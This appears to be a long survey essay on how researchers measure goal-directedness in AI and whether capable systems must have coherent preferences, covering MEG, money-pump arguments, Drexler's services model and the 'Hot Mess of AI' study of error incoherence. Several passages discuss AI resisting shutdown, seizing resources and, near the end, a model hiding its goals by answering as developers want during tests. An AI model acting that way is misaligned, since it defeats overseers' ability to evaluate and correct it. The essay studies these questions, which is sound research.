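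Kosoy related the measure to Yudkowsky's. If the goal and the beliefs are fixed, g is essentially the 2008 optimization power, with policies in place of outcomes and a baseline distribution in which a policy of complexity C has probability 2^(−C). The simplest policies that do well make up most of the probability of doing well, so taking the negative logarithm roughly recovers their complexity. Kosoy's measure doesn't require imagining a world without the optimizer, but it does require choosing a programming language in which to measure complexity. It also requires ruling out every simpler policy that does as well, which is hopeless for most real systems. A thermostat gets almost no bits, because a simple rule keeps a room warm just as well.

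### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. It argues that what a system actually does is not enough evidence of agency, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

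Their main example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right square 90 percent of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way on a quarter of its moves. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. If the ice instead reversed three moves out of four, choosing right would succeed only 30 percent of the time, and a mouse that had learned about the change would choose left.

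The experimenter changes one such feature of the world at a time, holding the others fixed, and records whether the mouse's policy changes. Two further tests show why it changed. If the policy no longer responds once the mouse's choices have no effects, the mouse was responding because of those effects. If the mouse stops responding to the ice's position once that position has no influence on getting the cheese, the position mattered only as a means. The result is a causal diagram that classifies each variable as a decision, something an agent values for its own sake, or neither.

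Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, but real animals and programs don't. The procedure can also wrongly draw agents that share a goal as a single agent, such as a robot and the person it helps.

A thermostat fails the test, because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had rewired to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a game-playing network as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because its policy is frozen. This attributes the goal to whatever did the adapting, which is often the designer or the training algorithm. A frozen language model is a less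 clear case, because it may act differently if a user tells it that its actions now have different effects.

The method can be used to check safety claims. An earlier proposal was to reward a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers usually build such a model from data on past users' behaviour. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the system's policy. The system may therefore still be influencing people in a goal-directed way, though the usual diagram of the proposal doesn't show this.

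### How well a goal predicts the next action

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes, returns to prediction but gives a number instead of a yes or no. It requires a causal model, or at least an environment in which researchers can try out policies. They choose which variables count as decisions and propose a utility function. For each level of success that a policy could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. They then use each of these policies as a forecast of the system's actions and keep the best one. The score is

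MEG = Σ E[log₂ f(d) − log₂ (1/n)]

where f(d) is the probability that the best forecast gives to the action d, n is the number of available actions, E is an average over the system's behaviour, and the sum runs over its decisions. The second term is the score of blind guessing. Using the most random policies avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse sees it and moves left or right. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best forecast gives its actions a probability of 1, and blind guessing gives them 1/2. The score is log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/2) = 1 bit per decision. A mouse that picks a side at random scores 0, because no forecast can beat guessing. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.28 bits.

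| Mouse | MEG per decision | Average optimization power (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last row differs because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's level of success is an accident, and constant failure is as unlikely as constant success. The paper notes that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, though it does in Wentworth's code-length version. The score is always zero for a goal the system can't affect.

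If a system's goal is unknown, researchers can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that scores highest. The paper tested both approaches on a simulated grid with a cliff, a goal region and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. When the goal region grew from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the algorithm searched for the highest-scoring goal instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one it was optimal for.

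The scores also depend on how the forecast models mistakes. A policy that moved at random one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the true reward, but 26.1 when the algorithm could choose the goal. MEG's forecasts give serious mistakes a lower probability than minor ones, but this policy was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' model of mistakes would have fit it better.

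*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges two further weaknesses. First, every system without randomness gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the goal, so the paper advises against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Second, the score covers only the situations the system has met. An agent trained in mazes where every door is red gets the same score for seeking doors as for seeking red things. The paper suggests that applying MEG to changed situations, as Kenton and colleagues do with their own test, might distinguish these goals, but leaves this to future work.

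It also criticizes *Discovering Agents*, although the two papers share some authors. The earlier method needs someone to label which variables describe how the world works and which describe what happens in it. It finds an agent in a diagram of the mouse that has these labels, but none in an equivalent diagram without them.

The five measures require different things in advance:

| Measure | What the researcher supplies | Result |
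|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | a programming language and the agent's rewards in all computable environments | a number from 0 to 1 |
| Agents and devices | observed behaviour, a model of the environment, a list of goals and a set of mechanical rules | the probability that the system is an agent |
| Kosoy's measure | a policy, a measure of complexity and a standard set of beliefs | bits |
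| Discovering agents | a choice of variables and experiments that change how they affect one another | a diagram of decisions and goals |
| MEG | a policy or record of behaviour, a causal model or test environment, and a goal or class of goals | bits, never negative |

Only Kosoy's measure is explicitly connected to the 2008 formula. Kenton and colleagues cite Flint's essay on optimizing systems, which builds on that formula. *Agents and Devices* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* cite neither the formula nor the essay. They come from Dennett's philosophy and from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer what someone wants from what they do.

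### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first objections are technical. If there is no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do nothing better than wander at random, so it behaves the same as a mouse with no goal. The same is true if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes.

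MEG gives a score of zero in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard replied that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. But MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, and a score of zero means that the mouse's behaviour provides none. They are right that the result depends on how one describes the situation, because counting different ways of falling into the black hole as different outcomes can change the answer. They also accept that one could first measure what a system is able to do, and then compare its behaviour with the best use of those abilities.

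Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour. Adding a condition makes any goal more specific, and the behaviour seen so far may fit every version. In the cliff experiment, for example, the narrower goal explained the behaviour better than the true one. Researchers can rule out some goals by giving the mouse a different food and watching what it does. They can't test every distinction, but a particular decision may depend on only some of them, such as whether a system would still obey its operators if nobody were watching.

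Rajcic and Søgaard also considered two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. Each mouse's best choice depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of possible decisions grows. They took this as a sign that the framework is inadequate. But Kenton and colleagues' diagrams allow agents' policies to depend on one another, and a quantity can be objective even if it is too hard to calculate.

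They argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while it represents only something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a probe to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into two groups is hardly goal-directed, and the probe used only raw weights. The probes in the Sokoban experiments used a network's activity while it played, and they did find its plans.

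Rajcic and Søgaard proposed simulating many interacting agents and watching how their behaviour develops, instead of using a measure. They concede that existing measures may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. This is close to the position of Orseau and colleagues, who called their own probability subjective from the start. It is also close to that of Kenton and colleagues, who wrote that the choice of variables is a "frame" and that a variable may count as a decision in one frame and not in another. For instance, if the variable an agent values is missing from the diagram, their procedure marks the immediate causes of that variable as the goal.

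Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adopt an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses. They argue that each condition depends on an observer's choices. A person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be described as having 20°C as its goal. Whether a fixed table of responses adapts depends on whether adaptation means any change in output or only a change to the table.

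Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither an exact definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Nobody has given a rule for converting one observer's judgement of agency into another's, as physics does for observers who disagree about a train's speed. Even if agency depends on the frame, some frames can be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would bring back something like Dennett's criterion. Observers who agree on the variables, the possible goals and the treatment of mistakes will calculate the same MEG, and whether the thermostat keeps switching on the rewired heater doesn't depend on the observer.

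McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) answered part of the dispute mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They treated an attributed state of mind as an imaginary environment in which "success" may occur at some point. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imaginary environment needn't resemble the real one, because it includes what the system supposedly believes.

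They showed that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be a trivial one that assumes a world where success is impossible and all behaviour is equally good. This makes Hanson's objection precise, at least when the observer may choose beliefs as well as goals. They also showed that an attribution can single out one policy if and only if that policy involves no randomness. If tossing a coin between two actions is optimal, always taking one of them is optimal too, so the attribution fits more than one policy. The exception is a system with limited memory, for which random choice can be the only best policy. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the full mathematical treatment.

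McGregor and colleagues also proved that an observer can always update the beliefs attributed to a system by assuming at each step that the system hasn't yet succeeded, as long as the system's memory is unlimited. For example, someone trying combinations on a lock who can't tell whether it has opened should carry on as if it hasn't, because nothing she does now matters if it has. The beliefs that best explain a system's actions may therefore differ from what an impartial observer with the same evidence would believe.

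In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo examine a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. POMDPs are decision problems in which an agent can't see the whole state of the world. Biehl and Virgo check whether the internal states change as beliefs should when new evidence arrives, and whether the system's actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. These checks rule out some interpretations that behaviour alone would allow. But McGregor and colleagues point out that, in related work on belief alone, the conditions for such an interpretation are fairly weak, and that where one interpretation exists, so do others.

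## Whether capable systems must have coherent preferences

With measures like MEG, researchers start from a system's behaviour and look for a goal that fits it. A different argument is that a sufficiently capable system can't have preferences that work against one another, so it will act as if it had a single utility function. If this is right, the power-seeking theorems, which assume such agents, apply to powerful AI in general, and we can know this before anyone builds it.

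The 2008 posts already included a condition about coherent preferences. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky refused to call a process an optimizer while it cycles through preferences, like gene variants that keep displacing one another. But he made an exception for cycles whose intermediate states have high value in themselves. A commenter gave the example of a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner's choices vary because after eating, for example, he would rather read. Someone who sees only his choices might think his preferences are circular. Much of the later debate is about how widely this exception applies.

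### Money pumps and the four axioms

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a story from the 1950s about an academic with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank matters more to her than $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference in pay is large enough to outweigh rank. She holds the full professorship, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange. She pays to become an assistant professor, then an associate professor, then a full professor again. She has lost $60 and holds the contract she started with, so the dean can repeat the cycle.

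If she knows the dean's plan, she can protect herself. The second trade would lead to the third, which would leave her a full professor but $60 poorer. She would rather be an assistant professor and $20 poorer, so she stops after one trade. But the dean can still exploit her with a different sequence of offers. He first offers her the full professorship for $20. If she declines, he offers the associate professorship for nothing, and if she declines that too, she can choose freely between full and assistant. She knows she would choose assistant at the end, so she would take associate at the second step. Declining the first offer would therefore make her an associate professor. She prefers to pay the $20 and be a full professor, although she could have had that job for nothing by declining both offers and choosing it at the end.

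No utility function produces such a circle, because three numbers can't each be larger than the next all the way round. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences among gambles fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
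3. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses such arguments to explain why he reasons about advanced AI in terms of expected utility, though nobody has seen such an AI. The argument is that violating the axioms leads to losses with no compensating gain, and a strong enough optimization process should remove mistakes that are easy to find and correct. Yudkowsky concludes, as quoted in Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), that human observers should not expect to predict in advance any particular violation by a highly optimized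 agent. This is a weaker claim than saying that the agent makes no such mistakes.

### A utility function for twitching

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. If it can twitch or keep still once a second for five seconds, there are 32 possible sequences of actions. Give the sequence of five twitches a utility of 1 and every other sequence a utility of 0. The robot is now a perfect maximizer. The same recipe works for any fixed policy:

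U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one the policy would take at that point, and 0 otherwise

Under the function above, the robot would not seize resources to protect its ability to twitch, as one reader worried it might, because a single second spent on anything else reduces its utility to 0. A robot that wanted as many twitches as possible might do so. One can also build the function by adding up rewards. If the first twitch is worth 1 point, the second 1/3, the third 1/9 and so on, all later twitches together are worth at most half a point, so the robot would never skip one now to secure a million later.

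Hanson had already remarked in 2008 that any behaviour fits some preference. Shah later used this point to challenge the step from coherence to danger. He pointed out that in a world without chance, where an AI could foresee everything, we could infer little more from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem than that the AI's ranking of outcomes is transitive. Nobody would conclude from transitivity alone that the AI will take over the world. Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI, but for reasons unrelated to the theorem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts his logical point.

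*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by Ronny Fernandez, calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. One way to make the connection is Yudkowsky's 2008 condition that attributing a goal should shorten the description. The twitching robot's utility function fails this condition because it only restates the robot's policy. But the test then depends mainly on how briefly the goal can be described, and coherence adds little.

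Ngo asked what it would mean for real behaviour to be incoherent. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, among outcomes of which only one will happen, while Yudkowsky's argument concerns what an agent does over time. Someone might pay $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return. If the outcomes are whole histories of the world, she may simply like round trips, and nothing she does could count as incoherent.

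If the outcomes are momentary states of the world, her trip looks like a mistake, but this definition has its own problems. No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though Ngo accepted that a very capable agent would probably protect its own. The definition also rules out sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world in the final year shows whether that happened. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip. To call her incoherent, an observer has to decide that these differences don't matter. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour, though he later lost confidence in his two definitions.

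### Goals about distant outcomes

Both objections rely on letting an agent care about every detail of a history. In 2024 Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell proved a toy theorem about agents that care only about how things end. Suppose an agent can move between any of three rooms at each step, cares only about which room it is in when time runs out, and always stays where it is. If staying in room 1 is optimal, room 1 must be at least as good as rooms 2 and 3, because the agent could have moved to either. The same reasoning applies to rooms 2 and 3, so always staying put is optimal only if the agent values all three rooms equally.

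Suppose an agent in one of three rooms can stay or move to either of the others. It has 27 possible rules for its last move. Six of them lead from the three starting rooms to three different final rooms, so they fit a goal about the final room only if the agent is indifferent between all three. If no two rooms are equally good, the only rules that can be optimal are the three that always end in the same room. But each of the 27 is optimal for some utility function over whole histories. So a goal about a distant outcome does restrict behaviour, and more so when the agent has few ties in its ranking. The theorem doesn't show that capable systems will have such goals. An agent that always stays put isn't steering towards any final room, but nobody can pump money out of it because it never pays for anything.

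Yudkowsky replied to Shah that training rules out behavior the theorem allows. If developers reward a system for long-term results, a system that runs in circles will score badly, and training will remove that tendency, along with any preference for circular histories. Another commenter thought this was a good argument but pointed out that it makes two claims, that the system cares about outcomes and that a capable system that cares about outcomes will pursue them consistently. Coherence arguments support only the second claim. The first depends on what developers reward and what the system learns from it, and a network can learn something other than its reward, as Turner argued.

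The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers playing with a pretend stock market. They don't care about the money and just want the prices to show their favourite numbers, so the market is full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone replied that these players would soon run out of money, leaving players who trade consistently to set the prices. That is a fair description of markets, where bad trades lose the money needed to keep trading. But training discourages such waste only if it lowers the system's reward.

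Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence might push a system towards goals without logically requiring them, a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked. Suppose a warehouse robot usually tidies but sometimes undoes its own work. It could become consistent by coming to prefer exactly this mixture, but dropping the conflicting habit is a more natural fix, and it leaves a robot that tidies more single-mindedly. The argument seems plausible for systems that already pursue outcomes to some extent, but it gives much less reason to expect goals in a system that started with none.

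### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacked an earlier step in the argument. People in AI safety had often cited theorems as showing that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked those theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives describe which preferences fit a utility function and don't concern losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

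The weak point is completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone is indifferent between two pots of $10. Adding a dollar to one pot makes her prefer it. Now suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may well not make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It can't be indifference, because if she considered the egg and the album equally good, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album.

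Someone with a gap in her preferences can avoid a money pump by following a rule Thornley proposed, which is never to choose something worse than an option she has already turned down. Suppose she starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg. Without the rule, she might then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either, and she would have lost a dollar for nothing. Her preferences allow both swaps but don't force her to make either, so she can follow the rule without going against them. Having turned down the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

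The rule would be a problem if it made her choose against her preferences. That could happen only if everything still available were worse than something she had given up. If she knows all the trades in advance, can work out what she would do later, and has transitive strict preferences, she will foresee this and keep the better option. Thornley concluded that she can have gaps in her preferences and still avoid every money pump designed to exploit them, even though no utility function describes her.

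Gustafsson, whose book defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, would call this the sunk-cost fallacy. By the time she holds the album, the undamaged egg is gone, and he sees no reason why having once turned it down should matter to her. He thinks her mistake is the first swap. He admits that this simple pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, because she may keep the album, in which case the exploiter has only exchanged one item for another. His arguments for transitivity and independence also assume completeness, so a successful defence of incomplete preferences would weaken those too.

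Gustafsson asks what a rational agent should do, while the danger argument depends on what a capable machine will do, which is a partly different question. A developer could build an agent that remembers the options it has rejected, whether or not philosophers consider that rational. Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump. This works on an agent that accepts every such swap, but not on one that follows the rule. Another critic thought that an agent with one gap in its preferences is barely distinguishable from a maximizer. Thornley answered that it could have any number of gaps. He also granted that anyone who just tried to build the most powerful agent possible might well end up with something close to a maximizer.

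In a further reply, Wentworth and Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to close them. They treated such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose one member wants money and the other wants free time, and a coin toss decides which of two offers the committee receives: gain three units of money and give up one of free time, or gain three units of free time and give up one of money. If each member uses its veto, the committee refuses either offer. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains one unit on average of what it wants, because half of 3 minus half of 1 is 1. With that agreement, the committee behaves as if it had a rate of exchange between money and time.

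This pushes the agent towards completeness, but it doesn't determine which exchange rate between money and time the agent adopts. Any rate between one third and three units of money per unit of time would lead it to accept both offers. The agent also has no reason to settle on a rate for goods it never expects to trade against each other.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspected that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. He found a gap in the argument for continuity instead. An AI might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some disaster, and also to avoid a risk of 1 percent, 0.1 percent or any smaller figure. This violates continuity, because no chance of disaster is small enough for the AI to keep the penny. But it lowers its risk each time it pays, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales doubted that advanced AI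 would necessarily avoid this pattern.

Harris's summary of the paper lists the three claims that Bales rejects: that AI will avoid being exploited, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximizer of expected utility will do. Even if the first two were true, we would learn little from knowing that an AI's preferences are consistent unless we also knew what it wants. Bales suggests that it may sometimes be more useful to study which goals an AI would develop than to model how it decides.

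### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI has to be a single agent. He described a world of *comprehensive AI services*, in which separate systems each perform a limited task, such as translation, design, planning or prediction. One of the services develops new ones, so the collection can improve rapidly and eventually cover any task that people want done. The collection may produce agents, but its improvement doesn't depend on an agent that rewrites itself.

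In Drexler's view, coherence is easy to achieve and we learn little from it. He argued that a system can satisfy the four axioms however trivial it is and however much reasoning capacity it uses, because its goal can be as narrow as its task. A system composed of many such parts need not maximize any utility function as a whole, just as an economy of rational buyers and sellers has no single goal.

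Drexler also argued that strong optimization can narrow what a system is able to do, contrary to the usual worry about strong optimizers. He used "optimization power" to mean how thoroughly developers fit a system to a task, whereas the 2008 sense refers to how rare an outcome is. An engineer who optimizes a car for racing gets one that can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if developers penalize memory and computation use, strong optimization for translation should strip out abilities that translation doesn't need, such as planning a vehicle's route. This holds only if the task is limited in time and scope, developers penalize side effects and resource use, and separate abilities take fewer resources than shared ones. The language models that followed turned out differently, since one network can both translate and plan. Drexler wrote four years later that they had diverged far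 from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his general model still fitted well.

The main objection is that competition favours agents. A company that lets a system act on its own doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that agents are also likely to become more intelligent than passive tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on. One reader of Drexler's report added that an owner may want a system he can simply tell to go and make money, which no limited service provides. Kosoy doubted that leaving the final action to people would help much, because people who carry out a plan they can't understand are just doing what the machine tells them, and people who can understand it might as well let the machine carry it out.

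Drexler answered part of this. He distinguished AI research, which could run fast while people monitored it from outside, from decisions that affect the wider world. He argued that competitors gain little by handing over control of large strategic decisions, because the extra speed matters less and mistakes are serious. He also saw human guidance as part of a service's value, because clients want results that suit them. These replies are more convincing for a dam or a merger than for securities trading or cyber defence, where a delay of minutes can decide the result. He also did not claim that services would be safe. People could use them to do harm or to build dangerous agents.

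### Building agents that are not maximizers

More recent work assumes that people will build agents and examines whether those agents should have complete preferences. In 2024, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* proposed deliberately leaving gaps in an agent's preferences. It defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The proposed agent has preferences between courses of events of the same length, but none between a short one, in which someone shuts it down early, and a long one.

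For example, suppose the agent can collect three or five coins in a long run, or one coin before an early shutdown. It always takes five over three, but chooses at random between the early shutdown and either long run. No utility function can represent these choices, because if the shutdown were exactly as good as three coins and as five, then three and five would be equally good. The hope is that such an agent won't spend coins to prevent its shutdown. That also requires a condition on how it treats gambles, because resisting shutdown usually changes only the odds of a long run. The agent must also keep these gaps in its preferences, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument about closing them bears on whether the design would last.

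*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies the same idea to the people whose feedback is used to train AI. Developers usually ask them which of two answers is better and don't let them reply that the two can't be compared. Someone torn between a kind answer and a frank one may then choose differently on different days, and a learning algorithm will treat this reasonable person as unreliable. The paper concludes that present methods of alignment are flawed from the start. That is rather strong, since an AI has to give some answer even when people can't rank the alternatives. But forced choices do hide whether two answers are equally good or can't be compared, which developers could partly find out by slightly improving one answer and asking again. The "non-Archimedean utilities" of the title drop continuity instead of completeness,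 so that one good can outrank any amount of another.

*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* asks whether an agent with one fixed utility function is the only stable end point for a developing mind. Its author suspects that some minds might instead bring their parts into deeper harmony as they become more complex, but admits to not knowing. The idea has no mathematics behind it yet. For it to compete with the older view, its proponents would need to explain what keeps such a mind stable and how it fares in a world shared with maximizers.

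## What tests of current models show about goals and coherence

If the coherence arguments are right, a system's preferences should conflict less as it becomes more capable. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite with his "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. Humans seem to be the cleverest creatures on Earth, he pointed out, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage their own plans. If AI develops in the same way, it is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman skill.

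He tested the theory with a small survey. Four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence and six different people ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living things, institutions and AI models alike, the entries that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence.

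The survey measured people's judgements of coherence, which may depend on how they understood the word. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A single utility function explains a thermostat's behaviour well because a thermostat does so little, but it is a worse fit for a woman with a job and a dozen hobbies, even if none of them interferes with another. Readers also pointed out that people see intelligent things in more varied situations. An oak tree looks consistent where it stands, but an oak in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever when it needs water.

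Even if intelligence reduces coherence, that may not make AI safe. Sohl-Dickstein himself wrote that what something can achieve is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share that it uses coherently. By that measure, something with 100 units of ability that uses half of them coherently can achieve more than something with 10 units that uses 90 percent (50 units versus 9). One LessWrong commenter thought Google was less coherent than when it had ten employees, though it is more capable now.

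### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), Sohl-Dickstein and several co-authors later looked for the effect in AI models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would mind being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

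They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A clerk who always forgets to add sales tax makes biased errors, while the errors of one who hits random wrong keys are mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance with being a hot mess. Their main measure is

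error-incoherence = variance / error

This is a statistical property of errors, and it doesn't directly show whether a system's preferences fit one utility function, which is what "coherence" meant in the arguments about money pumps.

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has an error-incoherence of 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. A better model with 0.05 for both has an error-incoherence of 0.50. Its variance is half the first model's, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because its squared bias is only one sixth as large.

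On SWE-bench, the goal is to pass every unit test, an automatic check of one piece of a program. If a model passes a particular test in a share p of its runs, its squared bias is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p) and its total error is 1 − p. Its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, is therefore p. A model that passes the test in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.1, and one that passes in nine runs out of ten has 0.9. With several tests, the ratio also depends on how the failures are spread. A model that always passes one test and always fails another has a ratio of 0, while a model that passes each of them half the time has a ratio of 0.5.

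### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with length across the models and tasks. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and the programming tasks by how many actions the models took. The ratio rises only if the failures also become less alike, because a model that fails a test every time has a ratio of 0. More mistakes alone therefore don't explain the result, though a LessWrong commenter thought it was trivially true because harder tasks lead to more mistakes.

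To check whether length was only a sign of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more scattered. Setting a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. So reasoning for longer doesn't always scatter a model's answers, and an unusually long attempt may just be a sign that the model is confused.

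Another LessWrong critic suggested that the pattern comes from the questions. For many of them, a short line of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers, whether a model or a person made them. If this is right, length still helps to predict when a model's errors will be inconsistent, but the comparison doesn't show that models lose track of a goal as they work.

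The results for model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks then had to find the lowest point by themselves. Larger networks got closer, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. This is the most direct test of their theory, since the networks' only task was to optimize.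 But the smaller networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, and nothing suggests they had a different target.

Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers in the average, while bias stayed the same. Agents in the real world usually can't do this, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged with other attempts once they've been taken.

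### Whether scattered errors rule out a goal

The objection about the smaller networks comes from *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM. He argued that the paper switched between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning. A rock is perfectly coherent by the paper's definition, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. A superintelligence that rarely erred could be highly incoherent if its few errors were random. He also complained that the paper leaves out models that hide their goals. Such a model would answer as its developers wanted during a test, apart from random slips, so nearly all its measured error would be variance.

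A commenter defended the paper by arguing that a system with great general ability but the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, like an agent in a platform game that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against the idea that training produces such systems. The commenter thought the experiments could fairly be described as "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

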